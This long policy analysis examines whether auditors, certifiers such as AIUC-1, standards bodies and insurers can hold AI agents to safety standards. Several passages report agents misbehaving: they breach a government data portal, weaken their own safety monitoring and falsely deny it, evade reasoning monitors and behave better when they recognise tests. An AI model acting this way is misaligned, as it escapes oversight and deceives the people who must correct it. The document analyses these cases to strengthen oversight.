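Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put about half of them under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

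1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

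Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys in both groups:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
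| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' readings of chimney dust that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks of chimney dust that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors put nearly three-quarters of their dust readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, where a report looks believable and attracts little attention. The new system reduced this practice but did not end it.

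Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre on one common measure of water pollution, for which the legal limit is 30. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the readings from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group are capped. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution.

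The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, while the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Accurate audits reduced pollution because a regulator acted on them, and a government that is loosening its rules may not do so. A customer, insurer or court would then have to act when an audit finds problems with an AI agent.

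The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors could still win clients by being known for leniency. Paying for accuracy also seems to have helped, since reported pollution jumped under the new system just as the bonuses began. About 30% of the factories in each group submitted no audit in a typical year, a problem that better auditors could not fix.

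The Bangladesh Accord had already stopped factories from choosing and paying their own inspectors. A private body can therefore adopt part of the Gujarat reform without a statute, if it can persuade firms to accept auditors they did not choose.

### A certified factory and two classed tankers

In 2012, the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, burned weeks after it was certified to SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers fire safety. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of the more than 250 people who died. The Italian certifier RINA had issued the certificate after a Pakistani subcontractor inspected the factory. A Pakistani court later convicted two men of arson, but usable exits are among the first things a safety audit should check. RINA denied responsibility.

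RINA had started out as a ship classification society, and it had also classed the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker that broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. The ship's owner had moved it to RINA from another society, Bureau Veritas, the year before. In 2008 a Paris court found that RINA had been careless in renewing the ship's certificate and convicted it over the pollution, together with the oil company Total and the people who owned and managed the ship. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

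The *Prestige* case ended differently. The 26-year-old tanker, classed by the American Bureau of Shipping, broke up off Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. Spain sued the bureau in New York for its losses, but in 2012 an American appeals court rejected the claim because Spain had not shown that the bureau was reckless. A classification society's liability thus depended heavily on where the victims sued and what they had to prove.

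The EU responded by regulating the societies. Under rules adopted after the *Erika* sank, a society that inspects ships on behalf of an EU country may have to compensate that country for damage caused by the society's negligence. When a ship changes society, the new one must obtain the ship's records and check that overdue repairs are complete before issuing full certificates, which makes it harder for shipowners to escape a strict surveyor. Since 2009 the European Commission has also been able to fine societies, and they have had to fund an independent body that checks their quality.

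These rules make leniency more expensive for classification societies, but the shipowner still chooses and pays the society. Large oil spills became rarer in the following years, but it is hard to attribute the decline to the classification rules because governments were also phasing out single-hull tankers.

### One company with four roles

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that launched the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents in 2025. Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Separate auditors collect the evidence and write the reports. AIUC accredits these auditors itself, whereas certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 answer to outside accreditation bodies such as Britain's UKAS.

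The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor. Schellman, an American assessment firm, was the first auditor that AIUC accredited, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. Competition between auditors may lower prices, but it also lets a company switch if its auditor is strict.

A company can get a lenient result even from an honest auditor by narrowing what the audit covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the company decides which agent and which of its tools to submit. A travel agency could get certification for the agent that answers luggage questions and leave out the one that spends customers' money. Public rules can have the same weakness. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools that was apparently too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour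 much.

Outsiders also hear more about passes than failures. CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its own AI products after more than 900 technical tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. The AI coding companies Cursor and Lovable hold certificates too. Customers could judge the standard better if AIUC also published how many applicants failed or had to make serious changes.

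### Whether insurance keeps the certifier honest

Critics compare AIUC with the credit-rating agencies, which charged the companies whose bonds they rated. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

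AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money by certifying dangerous agents, because their insurance business would have to pay for the damage. This is an important difference, since the rating agencies did not have to compensate investors when a highly rated bond defaulted. But the reply holds only if AIUC's expected losses from a lenient certificate are larger than its profit from granting one:

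added chance of a major claim × amount AIUC itself would pay > profit from the certificate and policy

Suppose certifying a risky booking agent earns AIUC $200,000 a year and adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a major claim. Certifying the agent then loses money only if AIUC would expect to pay more than $20 million of that claim from its own funds. If it would pay only $5 million, because the policy has a low limit or other insurers share the risk, certifying the agent adds $50,000 a year to its expected losses and is still profitable.

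AIUC's size also limits what it can lose. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that it raised $15 million in its first funding round in July 2025. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a short commentary, reports that it had raised $40 million by September 2026 and describes the company's premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. Even if AIUC still had all $40 million, it could cover only a fifth of such a loss, or two claims of $20 million, and would then have nothing left to lose. Several large claims could arrive together, because most agents run on a few companies' models and one flaw could affect many agents.

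Before 2008, American bond insurers such as Ambac guaranteed far more mortgage investments than they could afford to cover, even though they had to pay when those investments failed. Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

AIUC also has no direct exposure to losses from a certified agent if the owner doesn't buy its insurance. Insurance gives AIUC a reason to estimate an agent's risk accurately, but not necessarily to publish the estimate. It could certify a risky agent and charge a higher premium, while customers saw the same certificate a safe agent would get. AIUC's reply would be more convincing if it published how much of a loss it would bear itself on each certified agent, after reinsurance.

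### What the accountants add

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established type of accountant's report on a company's controls over its information systems. The Journal of Accountancy describes the certification as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

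Accountants work under professional rules that a new certification company lacks. In a submission to the US government, AICPA (2025) noted that its standards cover independence "in both fact and appearance". Accountants also need a licence, and other firms review their work. An accountant who signs a false report therefore has more to lose than an auditor that no professional body oversees.

The profession has not solved the problem of clients choosing their auditors, however. Zeltser warns that auditors who compete for repeat business by promising "fast and easy" reports have threatened SOC 2's credibility. The AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance on spotting risks in SOC 2 work, according to the Journal of Accountancy. AIUC also promotes speed. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani said in a Schellman announcement that the two companies' partnership made certification "faster and more efficient".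 Speed alone is not a sign of leniency, since honest companies also want quick audits, but it makes independent re-checks more important.

### Who counts as an auditor under the White House Accord

The accord commits six companies to hiring outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may perform the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then approve them. California's AB 1405 forbids this for registered auditors, but the accord does not.

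Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits. Strict rules on auditors' qualifications would probably help established firms like hers and keep out some competitors. Her criticism is still sound, because two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

### Independence rules for AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for AI. It proposes that auditors have no direct financial stake in the company they assess and avoid relying on one client for much of their income. In other fields, the threshold for one client's share of an auditor's fees is often 10% or 15%, but the paper suggests a higher one for AI because there are so few developers to audit. It also proposes a waiting period when staff move between auditors and AI companies, and a separate body that can inspect auditors' work and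 revoke their credentials.

| Gujarat reform | Closest proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor at random | Standard contract terms, to make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor |
| A central pool pays a flat fee | Fees that do not depend on the result, and urgent research into other ways to pay |
| Engineers repeat 20% of readings unannounced | An oversight body that examines the quality of audits |
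| Accurate auditors earn more | Loss of credentials for bad work |

Most of the firm proposals resemble Gujarat's old system more than its reformed one. The old system's time limits and threat of disqualification did not keep auditors honest. The AI proposal is stricter in some ways, especially because it has a dedicated body to check the auditors. But that body would have to repeat tests regularly, as the engineers did, because penalties have little effect if nobody discovers false reports.

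Brundage and colleagues recognise that fees independent of the result are not enough, since an auditor may still want the next contract. They list several alternatives, including payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on which works best. They see particular promise in insurers, who profit from measuring risk accurately, though two of the paper's many co-authors work at AIUC. Payment by insurers would raise the same question of how much the insurer stands to lose.

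AI auditors also depend on their clients for access. An outside evaluator, even one funded by charity, may need a developer's permission to examine its next model before release, and could lose that permission after a harsh report. A central pool would not fix this, because the developer could still refuse access. The rules would have to guarantee access as well as payment.

Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. Only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in safety assessments of the most advanced models, and a developer may have good reason to keep a particular specialist away from its secrets. An independent body could still list qualified auditors, let the developer reject one or two for stated conflicts, and choose at random from the rest. Random assignment would be easier for certifying ordinary booking agents, since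 more firms can do the work and it exposes fewer secrets. AIUC already accredits its auditors, so it could assign them to clients and pay them from pooled fees without a change in the law.

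## Can tests certify how an AI agent will behave?

Even an auditor with no reason to please its client can certify only what it can check. Tests can expose an AI agent's faults and put a rough upper limit on how often it fails under test conditions. They reveal much less about what it will do in situations nobody tried, or after its developer updates the model. A certificate is more reliable when it covers what the agent is able to do, such as which accounts it can reach and how much it can spend.

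### Certifying a firm or testing an agent

To certify a travel agency's AI management under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor would ask whether anyone has assessed the risk that the booking agent overspends, who is responsible for that risk and whether staff follow the agency's procedures. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then checks how well it works in practice. The agency could pass even if its agent sometimes bought the wrong ticket, as long as the agency had a working process for finding and correcting such errors.

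ISO (2025) published a separate standard for the certifiers themselves, ISO/IEC 42006, which covers their competence and impartiality. Certifiers are still scarce in some places. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had approved only four for ISO/IEC 42001 by September 2026.

AIUC-1 examines a particular agent and includes tests of what it does:

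| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | An organisation's system for managing AI | A particular agent or product |
| Main evidence | Policies, records and evidence that the firm follows them | Policies and technical controls, plus tests of the agent |
| How long it lasts | Three years | 12 months |
| Checks in the meantime | An audit every year | Tests at least every three months |

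Good procedures and tests can complement each other. A firm with good procedures is more likely to notice when its agent goes wrong, and a test can reveal a fault that the procedures missed.

### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC published the full requirements in July 2026 as an attachment to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, and Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, describe the procedure from the side of an auditor and a certified company:

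1. **Scope.** The company chooses which agent to submit. Sigman, who works for the auditor Schellman, says companies usually start with the agents that could do the most damage.
2. **Required controls.** AIUC compares the company's safeguards with the standard and helps it fill the gaps. The standard has 51 requirements, which break down into 130 controls, half of them mandatory. Which ones apply depends on the agent's abilities, so a voice agent faces different checks from one that writes code.
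3. **Adversarial scenarios.** AIUC runs thousands of tests on the live product, modelled on real AI failures. They try to make the agent leak data, invent facts, obey hidden commands or misuse its tools.
4. **Audit.** An accredited auditor examines the evidence. Sensiba says this includes the production code, configuration and logs. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.
5. **Retests.** AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and an auditor reviews the controls every year.

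Certification typically takes four to eight weeks. ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Its customer Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified a voice agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. This was quick partly because ElevenLabs' platform already meets up to 75% of the requirements for the companies that build on it. BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

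The most important requirement for a booking agent is probably the one on tool calls, the commands an agent uses to operate other software. The company should restrict the agent to approved tools, check each command before it runs, cap the number and value of transactions, and keep a record. Outside testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority, for example by issuing an unauthorized refund.

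Several safeguards that a customer might take for granted are optional. A company can earn the certificate without requiring human approval for sensitive actions, giving users a way to pause or stop the agent, or keeping tamper-evident logs. Two certified agents can therefore differ a good deal in safety, and a buyer has to read the audit report to find out how.

The standard protects the certified company and its customers better than it protects outsiders. It requires the agent to tell users that it is an AI, but does not clearly require it to tell the websites it visits. Giving each agent a verifiable digital identity is also optional, so an agent that looks like an ordinary Chrome browser to an airline could apparently still qualify. The main evidence on misuse in cyberattacks or weapons-making is the model developer's own test results. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*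 also warns buyers that companies can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone.

### What 5,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a booking agent passes 5,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 5,000 tests, this chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.06%, which the rule used earlier for rare disasters gives directly:

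3 ÷ 5,000 = 0.0006 = 0.06%

If an agent passes 5,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.06%. An agent that takes 100,000 actions a day could still fail up to 60 times a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 5,000 tests are too few to establish that. To rule out more than one failure a day with the same confidence, the tester would need about 300,000 tests without a failure.

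The limit on the failure rate is looser for any single kind of failure. If ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each had about 417. Passing all 417 would only show that the failure rate in that category is below about 0.7%. How much this matters depends on the failure, since a traveller can tolerate a misfiled receipt more easily than a payment to a fraudster.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Testers often produce large numbers of tests by rewording the same scenarios. If 5,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 50 wordings each, and the agent nearly always responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the 5,000 tests provide little more information than 100 would. The limit then rises from 0.06% to about 3%.

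### When real use differs from the test

A more serious problem is that the 0.06% applies only to situations like those in the tests. Suppose 1% of real bookings involve something no tester thought of, such as an airline website that shows prices in the wrong currency, and the agent mishandles a tenth of them. These cases add 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate, or 100 failures a day, and running more of the original tests would not have revealed them.

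An agent might also fail less often in ordinary use than under test, because adversarial tests are deliberately harder than most bookings. But a fraudster who finds a hidden command that works can put it on a thousand web pages, and a low average failure rate does not protect the agent's users from it.

An agent can also change after the test. The travel agency might give its agent a new tool for issuing refunds, or the model developer might release an update. AIUC-1 requires the company to decide in advance which changes need approval and to test the agent internally before making them. An outsider might not test the changed agent until the next quarterly round, and at 100,000 actions a day, the agent could take nine million actions by then.

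AIUC acknowledges the problem. Its submission lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including a new model version, a rewritten prompt, wider permissions and a different type of customer. AIUC recommends retesting only the parts that the change could affect. This is cheaper than retesting everything, but someone has to know which parts those are, and a new model may affect all of them.

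Even small changes to the software around a model can affect its behavior. In two tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than the previous model did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A certificate for one product therefore proves little about another product built on the same model.

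### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better when something in a task suggests a test, such as an implausible company name or a password left in plain view, so its test results may not show how it will behave in ordinary use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. They usually detect it when the model writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like a test, so they can miss cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down.

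The problem persists in the newest models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety test report released with the model in November 2026, reports more signs that the model recognised evaluations. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the passages that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes tests less reliable. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert, forbidden actions when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not.

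This makes a pass weaker evidence of how an agent will behave. Suppose the booking agent recognises 4,000 of its 5,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 tests measure its normal behaviour, so the limit on its failure rate rises to 0.3%, or 300 failures a day. If it recognises every test, a perfect score is no evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. The tester usually cannot tell which case applies.

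Evaluation awareness matters less for unintentional errors. A model that confuses 7 June with 6 July will probably do so whether or not it recognises that it is being tested. AIUC also tests the live product, which removes some of the clues an artificial test environment would give. But a burst of several thousand hostile messages is also a clue, so testers who want to hide the test would have to mix their scenarios into ordinary traffic.

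### Which requirements apply to the incidents of 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A failure rate cannot be calculated from this count without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and how many failures nobody noticed. The individual cases are more useful because each can be compared with the rules a certified company would have to follow.

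One of the most serious was an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal in June, which the government did not hear of until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

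AIUC-1 has a requirement that bears on each of these failures:

| What went wrong | Closest AIUC-1 requirement | Why it might not have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| An agent entered a government portal | Restrict agents to approved services and raise an alarm when they try to reach others (B006) | An agent that is good at hacking may get past the restriction |
| The government heard about it months later | Have a plan for notifying customers, regulators and suppliers of a breach (E001) | The victim may be none of these |
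| Agents weakened the monitoring | Let only authorised people change the system's settings (B007) | An agent may be using an authorised person's account |
| An agent denied what it had done | Keep logs of the agent's actions (E015) | Protecting the logs from tampering is optional |

A relevant rule might not have prevented the incident. The auditor would also have had to notice that the safeguard was missing or weak, and the safeguard would have had to work against that particular agent. AIUC-1 is a standard for products, so it would not normally apply to an agent that a developer is still training or testing in-house. ISO/IEC 42001 could cover how the developer handles such risks, but its auditors would examine the procedures rather than try to make the agent break out.

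The table suggests that a certifier can do most about failures that depend on an agent's permissions. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether an agent's account has permission to switch off the monitoring, but it is much harder to predict whether the agent would ever try.

### How far NIST has got

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance and drafts on AI agents, but by early December 2026 it had no finished standard that a certifier could use to pass or fail an agent. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative at the start of the year. The law firm Pillsbury lists two early consultations that closed in March and April, covering how to secure agents and how to give them verifiable identities.

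NIST's work on agent identity was still a blog series in late October, when it published the second post, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. On 9 November, NIST released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, with comments due by 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. Certifiers need one because failure rates for prompt injection can't be compared if testers define the term differently.

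*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is the most practical document so far. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, a stage that AIUC-1 largely leaves out. They include securing the monitoring and notifying affected parties and the government. A developer that followed them would have told Australia about the Medicare breach sooner.

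The document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. An attack that tricks the agent with a hidden command does not count, because the attacker gave the instruction. The distinction helps engineers find the cause, but a traveller who loses money is harmed equally in both cases. A certificate based only on control incidents would leave out hidden commands, one of the most common ways to misuse an agent.

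NIST does not plan to write all the rules itself. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists "industry-led standards" as its first pillar and American dominance in AI as a goal alongside security. Private bodies will therefore probably have to decide how many failures to allow.

### Checking permissions and records instead

Supporters of certification reasonably reply that a certificate can cover facts an auditor can verify, such as what the agent has permission to do, what it has done so far and how quickly someone would notice a problem. It does not have to predict what the agent would tend to do in every situation it might meet.

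Limits on permissions are especially useful because they hold however the agent behaves. Suppose the bank that issues the booking agent's payment card refuses any payment above £500 and allows at most 20 payments an hour. If staff always detect and stop a malfunction within two hours, the most the agent can spend wrongly is

£500 × 20 × 2 = £20,000

An auditor can check the card's limits directly and time the staff's response in a drill. Neither check requires thousands of prompts, and the agent cannot pass by recognising that it is being tested. AIUC recommends that financial regulators track similar figures, including the value and speed of the transactions an agent can make and the time needed to detect and reverse errors.

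Records of real use also solve part of the sampling problem. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen actions a day for 30 days and find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 0.01%, or 10 failures a day for the agent in the example. More importantly, the sample comes from real bookings rather than cases invented by a tester. But the review can catch only failures that show up in the records, and only after they have happened.

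AIUC argues that auditors should rely on records of what the agent did, such as the tools and permissions it used and the approvals it received. It treats a model's written reasoning as an unverified explanation, because that reasoning may not match the steps the model took. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes evaded monitors that read its reasoning, which supports this view.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out that existing logs often capture isolated events without showing who delegated a task to whom. If a traveller's agent asks a second agent to find a hotel and the second agent pays for the wrong one, each company's log may look normal. Their proposed design would link the user's intention, the delegation and the resulting action. As of September 2026, no internet standards body had adopted it.

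Permissions and records leave two important gaps. An agent can do harm without exceeding its authority, for example by steering travellers towards hotels that pay the agency a commission. No spending limit would prevent that, so someone would have to compare the agent's recommendations with the alternatives. Some agents may also be skilled enough to get around their limits. A payment cap enforced by a bank is hard for an agent to remove, but a rule in software that the agent can edit gives little protection. The certifier should therefore check who controls each limit as well as what the limit is.

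### How an agent differs from a building or a ship

Inspectors of buildings and ships already work this way. The Bangladesh Accord's engineers checked whether factory exits opened and floors could bear the load, but did not try to predict when a fire would start. A ship surveyor examines the hull and machinery without certifying that the captain will navigate safely.

Physical inspection has some advantages over testing AI agents. A floor that holds ten tonnes will hold five, so an engineer can test the hardest case and infer the easier ones. But an agent that handles a complicated itinerary correctly may still fail on a simple one. Steel also corrodes slowly enough for a yearly survey to catch most of the damage, while a developer can replace an agent's model overnight.

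Agents are easier to monitor than ships in one respect, because software can record every action an agent takes and an inspector can check the record from anywhere, while a surveyor cannot watch every weld on every voyage. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues propose combining three kinds of audit for the leading AI developers: occasional deep reviews of how a company is run, a new review after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of anything that changes quickly. They warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

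For the booking agent, this would mean a certificate that names the model version, the tools and the spending limits, and that customers can look up online. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, already runs a public online registry of security certificates that could carry these details. In June 2026 it began letting companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. If the travel agency gave its agent a new tool for refunds, the entry would read "suspended" until someone had tested the change, much as a ship can lose its class when the owner neglects a repair.

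## Who can keep an uncertified agent out of the market?

Listing an AI agent as "suspended" in a registry has no effect until someone checks the registry and turns the agent away, as a port can turn away an uninsured ship. Insurers, corporate customers, card networks, model and cloud providers, and websites can each refuse an agent something it needs. So far, few of them ask for a safety certificate. Card networks have the best record of imposing a private standard on other companies. American insurers spent much of 2026 excluding AI from their policies, although supporters of private rules often place more hope in insurers than in card networks.

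### How an insurer could enforce a standard

Insurance gives customers less reason to be careful because the insurer pays part of the cost of their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. To limit it, insurers inspect customers, charge risky ones more, make customers pay part of each loss, and refuse to cover the worst risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) treats these tools as a kind of private regulation. An insurer could use them to enforce a standard for AI agents by charging less to cover a certified agent, or by refusing to pay a travel agency's claim if the certificate had lapsed. It could also exclude AI from ordinary policies and sell AI cover only to certified firms.

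Insurers can influence a firm more by refusing to cover uncertified agents than by offering a discount for certified ones. Suppose a travel agency pays $30,000 a year to insure its AI booking agent, and certification would cost $25,000 and earn a 20% discount. The discount would save only $6,000 a year, so the agency won't bother. But if no insurer will cover an uncertified agent, and a client worth $100,000 a year deals only with insured agencies, certification is worth buying.

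The second case depends on someone requiring insurance. Governments do this in shipping, which gives P&I clubs much of their power, but the law does not generally require owners to insure their AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) adds that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless they are also legally liable for it. A government that limits lawsuits therefore also weakens insurers. The European Commission has already withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, according to Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

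### When insurance makes firms safer

Trout works for AIUC, which sells this kind of insurance, though AIUC did not fund the research. The paper asks when an insurer's efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. There must first be a problem for insurance to correct, such as firms too poor to pay for the damage they do, competitors cutting corners, or overconfident founders. The insurer must then have the means and the motive to correct it. Trout's conditions fit the developers of the most advanced models better than the firms that deploy ordinary agents:

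| Condition that helps | Developers of the most advanced models | Travel agencies with booking agents |
|---|---|---|
| A few large customers | Yes | No, many small ones |
| Rare but very large losses | Yes | Mostly small, frequent losses |
| A specialised insurer, ideally owned by its customers | Possible, as in nuclear power | Harder, because the firms have little in common |
| Clear and strict liability | Unsettled | Clearer where the law holds a business responsible for its agent |

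Research on pollution insurance supports the second condition. Trout cites studies in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution did little good or even made firms less careful, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm. This is partly because a thorough inspection is worth its cost for a $200 million policy but not for hundreds of small ones.

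The nuclear industry shows how a specialised insurer can enforce a private standard. Its mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells policies only to members of INPO, the industry's safety body.

Trout proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use a "captive", an insurer that a firm owns and that covers only that firm. Insurers would probably not offer that much cover on their own, so the government would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten to make insurers pool the risk if they didn't. This might work, but a government that is loosening its rules is unlikely to pass such a law. Trout expects much less from requiring many developers and deployers to carry smaller policies, which is the kind of requirement that would apply to a travel agency.

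### What happened with cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can make most AI systems safer, because two decades of cyber insurance did little to reduce customers' risk. Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers had poor data. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

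Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Customers disliked intrusive checks, so many insurers relied on questionnaires that missed how well a company had set up its safeguards. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, so better security saved it little money. After a breach, the insurers' lawyers sometimes kept useful findings off the record in case of a lawsuit. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will likewise help customers avoid liability rather than prevent harm.

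Competition can also discourage insurers from investing in safety. When one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can win that customer with a lower premium, a point Trout credits to Schwarcz and another legal scholar, Kenneth Abraham.

Tech Policy Press credits cyber insurers' caution with helping to make multi-factor authentication common. This safeguard requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Trout argues that an insurer can insist on a safeguard like this even if it cannot estimate each customer's risk precisely. By the same logic, an insurer could require a bank-enforced spending limit on a booking agent. Requiring that the agent never mislead a customer would be much harder, because the insurer could not easily check whether it had.

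### The insurance market in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. Insurers had not priced or measured this risk. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) points out that the risk is hard to price because one faulty AI system can repeat the same error thousands of times before anyone notices.

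American insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, published optional AI exclusions in July 2025. By the end of July 2026, insurers had made 4,078 state-level filings of such exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). The filings do not show how many businesses lost cover.

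The broadest form excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. A builder who used AI for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job. A wrongly booked ticket would usually fall under professional liability insurance instead, but *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading there too. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

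An exclusion like this enforces a safety standard only if certified firms can buy the cover back. Otherwise, it treats certified and uncertified agents alike. Some insurers have begun to offer explicit AI cover, and Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* describes some British insurers as moving in this direction while American ones concentrate on exclusions. For example, CFC added AI to its intellectual property policy in September, after a similar move by Beazley (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

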